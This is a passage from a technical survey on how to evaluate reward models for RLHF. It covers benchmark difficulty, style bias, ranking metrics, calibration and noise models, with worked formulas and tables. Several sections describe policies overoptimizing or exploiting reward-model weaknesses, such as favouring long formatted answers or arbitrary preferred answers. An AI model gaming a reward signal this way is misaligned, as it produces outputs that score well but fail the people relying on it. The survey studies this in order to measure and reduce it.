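*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) grades pairs by whether style helps or hinders the reward model. It has about 1,300 prompts in chat, code, maths and safety. Outside safety, GPT-4o wrote both responses in each pair, and the rejected one contains an error. In one chat pair, the chosen response explains Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and the rejected one wrongly says it illustrates entanglement. Every response comes in three styles, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. The table shows the percentage accuracy of one reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, on the chat prompts.

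| Chosen response | Against concise rejected | Against detailed rejected | Against markdown rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 83.6 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Detailed | 99.5 | 66.1 | 49.7 |
| Markdown | 100.0 | 80.3 | 66.7 |

The three cells on the diagonal compare responses in the same style, and their average is the normal accuracy, 72.1%. The chosen response has the more elaborate style in the cells below the diagonal, which give an easy accuracy of 93.3%. The rejected response has the more elaborate style in the cells above the diagonal, which give a hard accuracy of 18.6%. The content is the same at all three levels, so this reward model is mostly responding to length and formatting.

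These levels are easy or hard only for a reward model that favors long, formatted answers. Most do, but SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 57.5% on the easy level to 67.6% on normal and 69.4% on hard. Among the 20 reward models with the highest averages, easy and hard accuracy correlate at −0.82, or −0.68 without SOLAR. Selecting models by their average exaggerates the negative correlation, because a model with a low score at one level needs a high score at another to be in the top 20. Even so, the easy and hard levels seem to measure a model's bias toward length and formatting, in opposite directions, more than they measure its skill.

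Liu and colleagues compared RM-Bench with PPO results for four reward models trained on different preference data. Across maths, code and safety tasks, the correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), against 0.21 for RewardBench. They used hard accuracy for maths and safety but normal accuracy for code, reasoning that code responses mostly share one format. That reason is sensible, but four reward models are too few to show whether they chose the right difficulty levels. Reward models with higher hard accuracy on chat also produced policies that kept more of their scores when the test corrected for style. RM-Bench may therefore be most useful to a team worried about style bias in its policy.

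### The rank-bin experiment

Wen and colleagues tested which response ranks give the best predictions. For every prompt, they collected a set of responses, sorted them by golden reward and divided the ranking into bins, such as ranks 5 to 10. They drew chosen responses from one bin and rejected responses from another, then measured each reward model's accuracy on these pairs. They correlated this accuracy with the share of the golden gain that each policy from their main experiment kept. They repeated the draw 64 times for each combination of bins and averaged the correlations.

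The most predictive bins depended on the method. For best-of-n, the correlation was higher when the chosen responses came from the middle of the ranking and the rejected ones from lower down. For PPO, it was higher when the chosen responses came from near the top and the rejected ones from the middle. The easiest pairs, which match responses from the top of the ranking with responses from the bottom, were not the most predictive for either method. The two patterns differ mainly in where the pairs sit in the ranking, so measuring only the gap between the responses would not have revealed this difference.

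Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimizes the policy more aggressively than best-of-n, so its responses rank higher under the golden reward and the reward model has to judge good responses correctly. Because best-of-n changes the responses less, they expect accuracy on middling responses to be more informative for that method.

The grid is based on only ten reward models, so its highest correlations are probably overestimates, and the broad pattern is more reliable than the result for any particular pair of bins.

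### Why stronger optimization makes the top ranks matter

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give a mathematical reason for the PPO pattern. When RL maximises reward with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal trained policy is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimization. Because of the exponential, the highest-scoring responses gain probability fastest.

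To see the effect of errors, they let the golden reward run evenly from 0 to 1 over the starting policy's responses. The reward model's scores cover the same range but may be in the wrong order. If $g(u)$ is the golden reward of the responses that the reward model scores at $u$, the trained policy's average golden reward is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}.$$

A reward model that reverses the order of the top half of the responses ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, and so does one that reverses the bottom half. This is because both responses in a random pair fall in the reversed half a quarter of the time. The table gives the formula's results at three strengths of optimization.

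| $\beta$ | KL divergence | Trained policy's responses from the top-scoring tenth | Golden reward, perfect model | Bottom half reversed | Top half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 15% | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 40% | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 86% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Under weak optimization, the two flawed models do about equally well. Under strong optimization, the model with errors at the bottom matches a perfect reward model, while the model with errors at the top is overoptimized: the golden reward rises to 0.63 and then falls. The two models would score equally on an evaluation set of random pairs, but on pairs from the top half, the model with errors at the bottom would score 100% and the other 0%.

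Zhang and colleagues also found that distinctions between good responses affect real RL runs. They had GPT-4.1 write rubrics for each prompt and refine them by comparing two responses, then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. Taking the two responses from a stronger model instead of a weaker one raised the policy's win rate against a reference model from 22.4% to 26.5% on health prompts and from 39.1% to 42.2% on finance prompts. Comparing four pairs of strong responses raised the rates to 31.4% and 48.9%. On one general set of prompts, switching from the weaker model's responses to the stronger model's added only 0.3 points. These experiments tested how to build a reward, not how to evaluate one, but they support the idea that RL results depend on judgements among the best responses.

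The theory explains Wen and colleagues' PPO result better than their best-of-n result. Best-of-n sampling with n = 1,280 has a KL divergence of about 6.2, well beyond the last row of the table, so it isn't gentle by this measure. Its results should also depend mostly on the top-scoring responses, and it is still unclear why middling responses predicted them better.

The formula also gives most weight to the responses that the reward model scores highest, which may not be the best ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) sampled 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect ones often varied more. Suppose correct responses have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while incorrect ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5.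 The reward model then ranks 71% of random pairs correctly. But if half the responses are correct, about 74% of those scoring above 4 are wrong.

Pairs chosen only from the top golden ranks would miss wrong answers that reward models tend to score highly. An evaluation set for strong optimization therefore also needs some of these answers, and finding them usually requires sampling many responses per prompt.

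### When pairs are too easy or too hard

Easy pairs stop being useful once reward models get almost all of them right. The top model in the original RewardBench paper scored 97.3% on Reasoning, so no later model could beat it there by more than 2.7 points. Harder pairs leave more room for improvement. Yet across the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, scores on the harder RM-Bench correlated at 0.98 with scores on the original RewardBench. Three of the 17 were deliberately bad, which inflates the correlation, but making a benchmark harder can still lower scores without changing the ranking much.

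Very hard pairs are also inefficient. Suppose a reward model's score is the golden reward plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The model correctly ranks a pair whose golden rewards differ by $\Delta$ with probability $\Phi(\Delta/(\sqrt{2}\,\sigma))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares a reward model with $\sigma = 1$ to one with $\sigma = 1.2$. The last column gives the number of pairs needed for the difference in accuracy to reach twice its standard error, if the two models make independent errors.

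| Golden gap | Accuracy, $\sigma = 1$ | Accuracy, $\sigma = 1.2$ | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63.8% | 61.6% | 3,760 |
| 1 | 76.0% | 72.2% | 1,060 |
| 2 | 92.1% | 88.1% | 430 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 99.1% | 970 |

In this calculation, the most efficient pairs are those that both models usually get right. The hardest pairs need almost nine times as many comparisons to detect the same difference in noise. The best gap between the two responses grows with the noise, so a set that separates weak reward models well may be too easy for strong ones. The calculation doesn't cover reward models that differ in a specific skill, such as spotting subtle factual errors. Separating those models requires pairs that test the skill, even if the pairs are hard.

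Wrong labels add to the cost of hard pairs. Lin and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B label the summaries and found that its accuracy fell as the human annotators' confidence fell. If a share $\epsilon$ of the labels is randomly wrong, a reward model with true accuracy $a$ will appear to have accuracy

$$a(1-\epsilon) + (1-a)\epsilon.$$

If 20% of labels are wrong at random, reward models with true accuracies of 90% and 70% will score 74% and 62%, so the difference shrinks from 20 points to 12. Detecting the smaller difference takes roughly three times as many pairs. Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because a labeller that prefers long answers will favour reward models with the same preference.

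Some pairs are hard because neither response is better. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) argues that reward models are often oversensitive, giving different scores to equally good responses, and that policies can learn to exploit these differences. If an evaluation set labels one response in such a pair as better, it gives reward models credit for a preference they shouldn't have. Designers can move these pairs to a separate test of ties, like the one in RewardBench 2.

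For the hard pairs that remain, labels from automatic checks are safest. Where those aren't available, people should verify the labels, as annotators did for RM-Bench. A reward model that disagrees with an unverified label on a hard pair may well be right.

### How reliable are difficulty labels?

A pair can be assigned the wrong difficulty level even when its preference label is correct. The best evidence on this is about prompts rather than pairs. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) had a model with 0.5 billion parameters answer each of 1,023 maths problems repeatedly, and labelled a problem difficult if at most 10% of the answers were correct. They then estimated the agreement between two independent rounds of labelling, measured as the number of problems labelled difficult in both rounds divided by the number labelled difficult in at least one.

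| Responses per problem | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| About 40 | 0.80 |
| 128 | 0.88 |
| 242 (projected) | 0.90 |

Most of the disagreement came from problems near the 10% threshold, where one or two lucky answers can change the label. With 32 responses per problem, resampling the same model produced about 81% as much disagreement as comparing separately trained models.

How researchers combine labels can matter even more. Chakma and colleagues started with 292 problems at or below the threshold and did five training runs. Excluding every problem that went unrewarded throughout at least one run left 74, while excluding only those that went unrewarded throughout all five left 228. Pooling responses before applying a threshold was also more reliable than combining separate yes-or-no labels. With 128 responses per problem, one pooled estimate gave an agreement of 0.88,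 compared with 0.79 when four batches of 32 had to give the same label.

Sampling noise also affects PPE's filter, which relies on 32 responses per prompt. A prompt needs at least four correct responses to reach the 10% cut-off. A prompt with a true pass rate of 10% has a 40% chance of passing. The chance is 7% at a true rate of 5% and 73% at 15%. This noise is harmless when removing extreme prompts, but pass rates this noisy would be a poor basis for sorting prompts into narrow difficulty levels.

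Preference pairs probably have a similar problem. Men and colleagues' filter uses only six verdicts per pair, two from each model, and picks from ten candidates. Some pairs will look hard only because these models happened to misjudge them, and will look easier when measured with other models. A designer can check for this by measuring the selected pairs again with models not used to select them. It also helps to leave out pairs near the boundaries between difficulty levels, and to use the estimated difficulty itself instead of a few levels.

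Unreliable labels for individual items don't always spoil a result based on many items. Chakma and colleagues trained policies on two datasets, one missing 5% of the usable training signal and the other missing 27.6%. The policies' accuracy differed by less than a point, although the experiment was too small to rule out differences of that size. Likewise, a reward model's average over hundreds of hard pairs may be stable even if many of those pairs could have been graded medium.

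### How the mix decides the ranking

The share of pairs at each difficulty level can determine which reward model ranks first. Suppose reward model A scores 99% on easy pairs, 85% on medium and 50% on hard, while B scores 95%, 75% and 65%.

| Mix of easy, medium and hard pairs | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 78.0 | 78.3 |
| 20/60/20 | 80.8 | 77.0 |
| 20/20/60 | 66.8 | 73.0 |

Both reward models are the same in every row. With easy pairs fixed at 20%, B scores higher once hard pairs make up more than about 35% of the set.

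The same thing happens with RM-Bench's published scores. With its equal weights, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B comes first at 70.1 and SOLAR is 14th at 64.8. If easy and normal pairs each had 20% of the weight and hard pairs had 60%, SOLAR would come first at 66.7 and Skywork would fall to 60.7. SOLAR would lead because its style bias is different, so a mix heavy in hard pairs doesn't necessarily rank the most capable reward model first.

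Wen and colleagues tested one combination of bins at a time, and there seems to be no published controlled test of which mix best predicts RL results. The case for mixing difficulty levels therefore rests on inference. The best ranks differed between methods, and a team may not know in advance how far RL will move its policy. The policy's responses should improve during a successful run, so early training depends more on judgements about middling responses and later training on judgements about good ones. The best gap for comparing reward models also depends on how noisy the models are.

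The closest evidence comes from Frick and colleagues, who scored reward models on six categories of human preference data, including hard and easy prompts, and rescaled the scores in each category to the same average and spread. They summarized each reward model by a quantile of its category scores. Low quantiles, which reflect a reward model's weakest categories, generally predicted Arena scores better than high ones, and the correlation for accuracy peaked at 0.80. They argue that this is because a policy can exploit any weak area during training. But the categories group prompts by topic as well as difficulty, and with nine reward models, 0.80 is indistinguishable from the 0.77 of their headline result. The finding is a reason to look at a reward model's weakest difficulty level as well as its average, but it doesn't compare different mixes of difficulty.

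Wen and colleagues' existing policies would be enough for a proper test of mixing, with no new RL runs. Researchers could build evaluation sets of equal size from middle-against-low pairs, high-against-middle pairs and several mixtures of the two, then correlate accuracy on each set with the results already obtained. A mixture might predict the results of both methods nearly as well as the best single combination does, or the less useful pairs in it might make its predictions worse.

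Until someone runs that test, a reasonable default is to include all difficulty levels and give more weight to comparisons among good responses when the planned optimization is strong. Fitting the weights to past RL results is risky with only nine or ten reward models, because some set of weights will probably fit well by chance.

Benchmarks should also report accuracy at each difficulty level, since overall accuracy can hide large differences between levels. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found such differences in policies in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*. They trained five models with RL, each on one difficulty level of the MATH dataset, and tested all five on every level. The models' averages were nearly identical, but the gap between the model trained on a level and the others was wider at harder levels.

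A developer who has scores for each level can weight them to suit the planned training. Each level also needs enough pairs to make the scores reliable. With 300 hard pairs and accuracy around 60%, each score has a standard error of 2.8 points. B's 15-point lead on hard pairs would be convincing, but a 5-point lead could easily be chance.

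## How many responses to compare and which metric to use

Ranking five responses to a prompt instead of two gives ten comparisons instead of one, and the reward model has to score only two and a half times as many responses. The ten comparisons overlap because each response appears in four of them, so they carry as much information about that prompt as somewhere between 2.5 and 10 separate pairs. Larger sets are also more like training, where best-of-n sampling and GRPO both compare many responses to one prompt. But they require a metric that combines several scores into one number, and the best choice may depend on how a team plans to use the reward model.

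### Five responses instead of two

Wen and colleagues prepared five responses for each prompt, computed nine metrics on them, and correlated each metric with the share of the golden gain that the policies kept. The table shows the Spearman correlations for most of these metrics and how much they varied across 64 redraws of the responses.

| Metric | What it measures | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
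| Accuracy, two responses | Share of single pairs in the right order | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |
| Accuracy, five responses | Share of all ten pairs in the right order | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
| Kendall's τ | Right pairs minus wrong pairs, as a share of all ten | 0.665 ± 0.016 | 0.686 ± 0.019 |
| Pearson correlation | Linear agreement between the two sets of scores | 0.663 ± 0.012 | 0.685 ± 0.016 |
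| ξ coefficient | How smoothly one ranking follows the other | 0.677 ± 0.026 | 0.688 ± 0.026 |
| Best-of-5 | Golden reward gained by keeping the top-scoring response | 0.666 ± 0.020 | 0.670 ± 0.024 |
| Expected calibration error | Gap between the reward model's confidence and its accuracy | 0.173 ± 0.016 | 0.063 ± 0.014 |

Every five-response metric except calibration error beat accuracy on two responses, but not by much. For PPO, using all ten pairs raised the correlation by 0.029 and switching to ξ raised it by 0.046. The two-response correlation varied by about 0.047 between redraws, so a lucky set of pairs could easily predict as well as a typical set of five. With five responses, this variation fell to 0.018, which is a more dependable benefit because a team builds its evaluation set only once.

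The ranking of the metrics means little. Without tied scores, Kendall's τ is exactly twice the accuracy minus one, so the two rank reward models identically. Wen and colleagues describe ties as rare, yet the correlations of these two metrics differ by 0.015 under PPO. Differences of that size between the other metrics are therefore not a good reason to choose one over another.

The ξ coefficient, which came out slightly ahead, also has a serious flaw for this purpose. To compute it, one sorts the $N$ responses by golden reward, writes down the reward model's rank $R_i$ for each, and adds up the jumps between neighbours:

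$$\xi = 1 - \frac{3\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}|R_{i+1}-R_i|}{N^2-1}.$$

With five responses in perfect order, the four jumps are all 1 and ξ is $1 - 12/24 = 0.5$, the highest possible value. The jumps and ξ are the same when the order is exactly reversed, so a reward model that ranks every pair backwards would also get the highest score. This probably did no harm among ten reward models that differed only in label noise, but accuracy or Kendall's τ is safer because public reward models sometimes score far below chance on particular kinds of pairs.

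The choice of responses in a benchmark can matter more than their number. RewardBench's original pairs predicted best-of-n results better (0.753) than any five-response metric in the table, though this was not true for PPO.

### Why calibration error predicts so little

A reward model's score gap implies a probability through the Bradley-Terry formula. Expected calibration error groups pairs by their score gap, compares the implied probability with the actual accuracy in each group, and averages the differences:

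$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $B_m$ is a group of pairs and $n$ is the total number of pairs. It had almost no correlation with PPO results and a weak one with best-of-n results. When Wen and colleagues used it to pick a reward model for best-of-n, the average reciprocal rank of the resulting policy was 0.364, barely above the 0.31 expected from a random pick.

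Calibration depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose a reward model separates every pair by 1 point and ranks 88% of them correctly. A gap of 1 implies a 73% probability that the ranking is correct, so the calibration error is 0.15. Doubling all the scores makes the gap 2, which implies 88%, so the error disappears even though the ranking hasn't changed.

A reward model can be well calibrated but useless. If it gives every response nearly the same score and ranks half the pairs correctly, its confidence of about 50% matches its accuracy. Calibration matters if a developer wants to read a score gap as a probability, but it is a poor basis for choosing a reward model for reinforcement learning.

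### Whether the extra responses are worth their cost

The comparison above gave the five-response metrics more data, so Wen and colleagues repeated it with a fixed number of prompt-response samples, where more responses per prompt meant fewer prompts. Adding responses was generally more effective than adding prompts, including when they replaced the policy with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Much of the advantage comes from having more pairs of responses to compare. With 5,000 samples, two responses per prompt give 2,500 pairs, while five give 10,000.

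The advantage shrank as the sample grew. Beyond about 5,500 samples, more data did not significantly improve the correlation. At that point the benchmark measures accuracy precisely enough, and the correlation is limited by the difference between ranking responses well and training a good policy, which more data of the same kind can't reduce.

People who label responses also cost money, and ranking five responses takes more work than choosing between two. To study this, Wen and colleagues simulated annotators who compare two responses at a time and sometimes make mistakes. The annotator picked the better response 73% of the time when the two responses' golden rewards differed by 0.5, and 88% of the time when they differed by 1. A sorting algorithm turned the comparisons into a ranking, and the budget was the number of comparisons.

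With equal budgets, using more responses per prompt still helped for best-of-n, but when the budget was small, the benefit faded quickly as the number of responses grew. For PPO, it gave no significant advantage. Sorting five responses takes about seven comparisons and produces ten ordered pairs, so each comparison yields only 1.4 pairs, and one mistake can rank a response incorrectly against several others. The same budget spent on single pairs would cover seven times as many prompts.

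The right number of responses depends on where the labels come from. For maths and code, an automatic check can label any number of responses with almost no extra effort, so four to six per prompt is an easy choice. If people have to rank the responses and the reward model is meant for PPO, there is no good evidence for using more than two per prompt.

### Strict accuracy and the matrix score

When a prompt has several chosen and several rejected responses, there are two common ways to score a reward model. Strict accuracy gives credit for a prompt only if every chosen response scores above every rejected one. The matrix score is the share of all chosen-rejected pairs in the right order. With $n$ chosen and $m$ rejected responses,

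$$\text{strict} = \mathbf{1}\Big[\min_i r(x,y_{c,i}) > \max_j r(x,y_{r,j})\Big], \qquad \text{matrix} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[r(x,y_{c,i})>r(x,y_{r,j})\big].$$

Suppose the chosen responses score 5, 4 and 2, and the rejected ones score 3, 1 and 0. The responses scoring 5 and 4 beat all three rejected ones, and the one scoring 2 beats two of them, so the matrix score is 8/9, or 0.89. Strict accuracy is 0, because the lowest chosen score, 2, is less than the highest rejected score, 3.

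Random scores give a matrix score of 50% on average, regardless of the number of responses. Under strict accuracy, chance is 25% for one chosen response against three rejected ones, 10% for one against nine, and 5% for three against three, so a strict score of 30% can be a good result.

Kim and colleagues argue that strict accuracy suits best-of-n, while the matrix score suits PPO. Best-of-n returns only the top-scoring response, so a single overrated wrong answer can spoil the result. PPO learns from the score of every response it samples, so a mostly correct ranking is still useful. If training used the example's average score of 2.5 as the expected score, the chosen responses would have advantages of 2.5, 1.5 and −0.5, and the rejected ones 0.5, −1.5 and −2.5. Training would push four of the six responses in the right direction, and the two wrong pushes would be the smallest. The matrix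 score of 0.89 describes this effect better than the strict accuracy of 0.

The argument for strict accuracy is strongest when there is one chosen response, because the reward model then gets credit exactly when best-of-n would pick correctly from that list. With several chosen responses, strict accuracy is a stricter test than best-of-n requires. In the example, best-of-6 would return the response scoring 5, which is correct. If a rejected response had scored highest, best-of-6 would have failed, but strict accuracy is 0 in both cases. A team interested only in best-of-n could record how often the top-scoring response is a good one.

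### Multi-response designs in mathematics

Kim and colleagues' designs I to P test these choices on maths problems. The table also includes design H, their best single-pair design, for comparison. All r² values are for MetaMATH-Mistral-7B. The third-to-last column shows the fit with γ, the measure of overoptimization. The last two columns are calculated from the scores of the individual reward models, 14 for best-of-64 and ten for PPO.

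| Design | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Metric | γ | Best-of-64 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | GPT-4o rewrite | 1 model | Pair accuracy | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| I | GPT-4o rewrite | GPT-4o, 3 styles | Strict | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| J | GPT-4o rewrite | 3 models | Strict | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| K | GPT-4o, 3 styles | GPT-4o, 3 styles | Matrix | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| L | GPT-4o, 3 styles | 3 models | Matrix | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
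| M | GPT-4o rewrite | 9 models | Strict | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| N | GPT-4o rewrite | 9 models | Matrix | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| O | 3 models | 3 models | Strict | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| P | 3 models | 3 models | Matrix | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

Designs H, J and M differ only in the number of wrong solutions that the correct one has to outscore. Going from one to three raised r² for best-of-64 from 0.83 to 0.92, and going to nine added only 0.02. For PPO, r² went from 0.73 to 0.74 and then to 0.67, so the extra wrong solutions didn't help. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that, at equal annotation cost, more responses helped for best-of-n but not for PPO.

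Three wrong solutions help because they widen the gap between reward models' scores. On design H, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, the strongest reward model under best-of-64, scored 86.1% and InternLM2-7B-Reward scored 75.1%, a difference of 11 points. On design J, they scored 72.9% and 55.1%, a difference of 18 points. With nine wrong solutions, the difference was still 18 points.

Designs O and P use the same six responses per prompt and differ only in the metric. Strict accuracy predicted best-of-64 results better (0.94 against 0.87) and the matrix score predicted PPO results better (0.83 against 0.74), as expected from Kim and colleagues' argument. The same calculation for Llama-3-8B-Instruct gives the same pattern with smaller differences. Strict accuracy has the higher r² for best-of-64 (0.89 against 0.83) and the matrix score has the higher r² for PPO (0.82 against 0.78). With nine or ten reward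 models, either PPO difference could be due to chance.

Designs M and N should provide another test of the metric, but N's published scores look wrong. If they were averaged over single pairs, they should be close to the scores on design H, which uses the same kinds of solutions. But Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.9% on H and only 42.7% on N, which is close to its strict score of 43.1% on J. Other reward models show the same pattern, so the scores published for N may not be matrix scores.

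Kim and colleagues found that the benchmark designs that best matched γ were not the best at predicting PPO results. They see this as a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A simpler explanation is that γ comes from best-of-n sampling, which uses the reward model's scores differently from PPO, so a metric that tracks γ closely suits best-of-n but not necessarily PPO.

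There is no need to choose one metric in advance. Sampling, labelling and scoring the responses takes most of the effort, and the same scores can be used to compute the strict, matrix and top-response results. It is useful to know before an RL run if these metrics rank the candidate reward models differently.

### Best-of-n lists and RewardBench 2

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested lists outside mathematics in *RMB*. They had GPT-4 Turbo grade responses from 14 language models, mostly to real users' requests, and arranged the responses into pairs and lists. Each list has one winner and two to five losers, and the reward model has to score the winner above every loser. The 19 reward models and judges they tested scored about 18 points lower on lists than on pairs, and their scores were further apart. For helpfulness, the standard deviation across models was about 12 points on lists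 and 7 on pairs.

The lists space the models' scores more widely, but the pairs separate the models at least as well relative to noise. The helpfulness part has 2,109 lists and 10,067 pairs, so a typical list score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, compared with 0.4 for a pair score if the pairs are independent. Item for item, the lists look better, which matters if each item is expensive to build.

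Lists also predicted results better than pairs in most of Zhou and colleagues' tests, which used reward models to select the best of five responses on chat and safety benchmarks. This is expected, because choosing the best response from a list is nearly the same task as best-of-5. They did not run PPO, which they considered too slow and unstable, so their tests don't show whether lists predict RL results better than pairs.

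Strict scoring also magnifies errors in the labels. Human annotators agreed with about 75% of GPT-4's preferences on the helpfulness pairs that Zhou and colleagues checked. Even if 90% of labels were right, a list with three losers would have all three labels right only 73% of the time, assuming independent errors. Zhou and colleagues tried weighting items more heavily when two large language models voted consistently on them, but the weighted scores didn't track best-of-n results any better. Strict accuracy is therefore most trustworthy where someone can verify which responses are right.

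Malik and colleagues chose a similar format for RewardBench 2. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one chosen and three rejected responses. They wanted more room between chance and a perfect score, especially on hard material. For example, several leading reward models score around 40% on precise instruction following. That is well above the 25% that random scores would get here, but it would be below chance on pairs.

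Malik and colleagues tested generative reward models in this format in two ways. They either showed the model all four responses and asked for the best one, or had it rate each response separately from 1 to 10. Separate ratings often tied, and a chosen response that shared the top rating with one other received half credit. For each model, they reported the score from whichever method worked better. A developer who plans to use only one of these methods in training should run the benchmark with that method, because the published score may come from the other.

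### Scoring several correct answers

The Ties domain covers prompts with many equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." Its score combines two tests. The first, strict accuracy, requires every correct answer to score above every incorrect one. The second requires the margin between correct and incorrect answers to exceed the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers.

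Suppose a reward model scores "red", "green" and "blue" at 5.0, 4.6 and 4.2, and the best-scoring wrong answer at 2.0. The correct answers differ by at most 0.8, and the lowest is 2.2 above the wrong one, so the reward model passes both tests. If "red" scored 9.0 instead, the order would still be right, but the correct answers would differ by up to 4.8. RL on those scores would push the policy towards always answering "red", even though the other answers are just as good. Malik and colleagues included the second test for this reason.

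Ranking accuracy alone would miss a reward model's arbitrary preference among correct answers. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B scored 96.6% on the Focus domain but only 67.4% on Ties. The weak correlation between Ties scores and best-of-16 results is only weak evidence against using Ties for RL, because such a preference does no harm when only one response is kept. Testing whether Ties predicts RL results would require measuring the variety of the trained policy's answers as well as their quality.

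### Which metrics predicted human votes

Frick and colleagues tested how well metrics predicted a different outcome, the Chatbot Arena scores of their nine DPO-trained policies. On the human preference data, ordinary pairwise accuracy predicted these scores best. Several metrics that combine a reward model's judgements into an overall ranking did worse, and two had almost no correlation with the scores.

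Frick and colleagues used each reward model's judgements on the preference data to rank the 20 language models that wrote the responses. They then measured the Spearman and Kendall correlations between this ranking and the one implied by human votes. Athene-RM-70B's ranking, for example, had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the human one. Across the nine reward models, though, these correlations barely predicted which one would train the best policy.

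Ranking language models averages over about 1,600 comparisons per model, so a reward model's errors on individual responses cancel out. With enough data, a reward model that prefers the better of two language models in 55% of their comparisons will rank them the same way as one that does so in 75%. The errors don't cancel out in training, where each wrong judgement produces a wrong label or update. Wen and colleagues' Spearman metric, which did fairly well, is a different measurement despite its name, because it ranks the responses to each prompt separately and then averages over prompts.

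On the correctness sets, accuracy and AUC predicted Arena scores better than measures from best-of-n curves, such as the correctness of the response selected from all 32 samples. (The matrix score is AUC calculated within a single prompt.) This is a little surprising, since the chosen response in each DPO pair was the one the reward model scored highest out of 16. But the rejected response came from a random rank, so the pairs also depended on how the reward model ordered the rest. Frick and colleagues suggest that best-of-n measures may be more useful for RL methods with a higher risk of overoptimization, but they did not test this.

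### Averages and weakest categories

The same experiment suggests that a reward model's scores in its weakest categories of prompt may predict results slightly better than its average score. Suppose reward model A scores half a standard deviation above the mean in all six categories, while B scores one standard deviation above the mean in five categories and one below it in the sixth. B has the higher average (0.67 against 0.5), but A has the higher minimum (0.5 against −1), so on this evidence A may be the better choice.

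Frick and colleagues attribute this to policies exploiting areas where the reward model is weak. In PPO, this could happen step by step. The policy happens to produce a kind of response that the reward model overrates, is rewarded for it, and so produces more of it. A small weakness could then have a large effect on the final policy.

In their DPO set-up, all the scoring was over before training began, so the policy couldn't find new responses that the reward model overrated. It could still learn from bad labels. If a reward model judged code poorly, it would sometimes mark a faulty program as the chosen response, and the policy would become more likely to write similar ones. The result is compatible with the exploitation argument but isn't much evidence for it.

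The effect could be stronger under PPO, where exploitation is possible, but nobody seems to have tested this. It could also depend on the prompts, since a weakness in code should matter little to a policy that sees almost no code in training or testing. Until there is better evidence, the lowest category score is more useful as a warning than as a replacement for the average. A team that finds a low score can check whether the category matters for its RL prompts and, if it does, read some of the responses that the reward model scores highest in that category.

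## What ranking accuracy leaves out

Ranking accuracy counts a reward model's mistakes but does not distinguish between kinds of mistakes. Some kinds damage a policy far more than others, so two reward models with equal accuracy can train policies of different quality. The policies would be equally good if every mistake came from random noise, but real reward models make other kinds of mistakes too.

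### If every error were random noise

Wen and colleagues work out the noise case. They assume that a response's score is its golden reward plus independent noise:

$$r = r^* + z, \qquad r^* \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_r^2), \quad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

High-scoring responses then tend to be good, but they also tend to have had lucky noise. A response that scores $c$ above the average has an expected golden reward of $dc$, where

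$$d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}$$

is the share of a score gain that is real. If the noise varies as much as the golden reward, $d$ is 0.5, and a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better.

Accuracy depends on the same quantity. Wen and colleagues solve for the relationship numerically, but it has an exact formula. Take two random responses to a prompt, and let $G$ be the difference in their golden rewards and $S$ the difference in their scores. Taking differences doubles every variance, so $G$ and $S$ have the same correlation as $r^*$ and $r$, which is $\sqrt{d}$. Rescaled to a variance of 1, they become

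$$G = U, \qquad S = \sqrt{d}\,U + \sqrt{1-d}\,V,$$

where $U$ and $V$ are independent standard normal variables. The point $(U, V)$ is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. $G$ is positive in one half of the plane, and $S$ is positive in another half, tilted by an angle of $\arccos\sqrt{d}$. The reward model ranks the pair wrongly when $G$ and $S$ have opposite signs, which happens in two wedges of that angle. Together the wedges cover $\arccos(\sqrt{d})/\pi$ of the full circle, so

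$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos\sqrt{d}}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{d}}{\pi}, \qquad d = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(\text{accuracy} - \tfrac{1}{2})\big).$$

An accuracy of 75% gives $\sin^2 45°$, or 0.5, and an accuracy of 90% gives $\sin^2 72°$, or about 0.90.

| Accuracy | $d$, the real share of a score gain | $\sqrt{d}$, the share of the golden gain kept by best-of-n |
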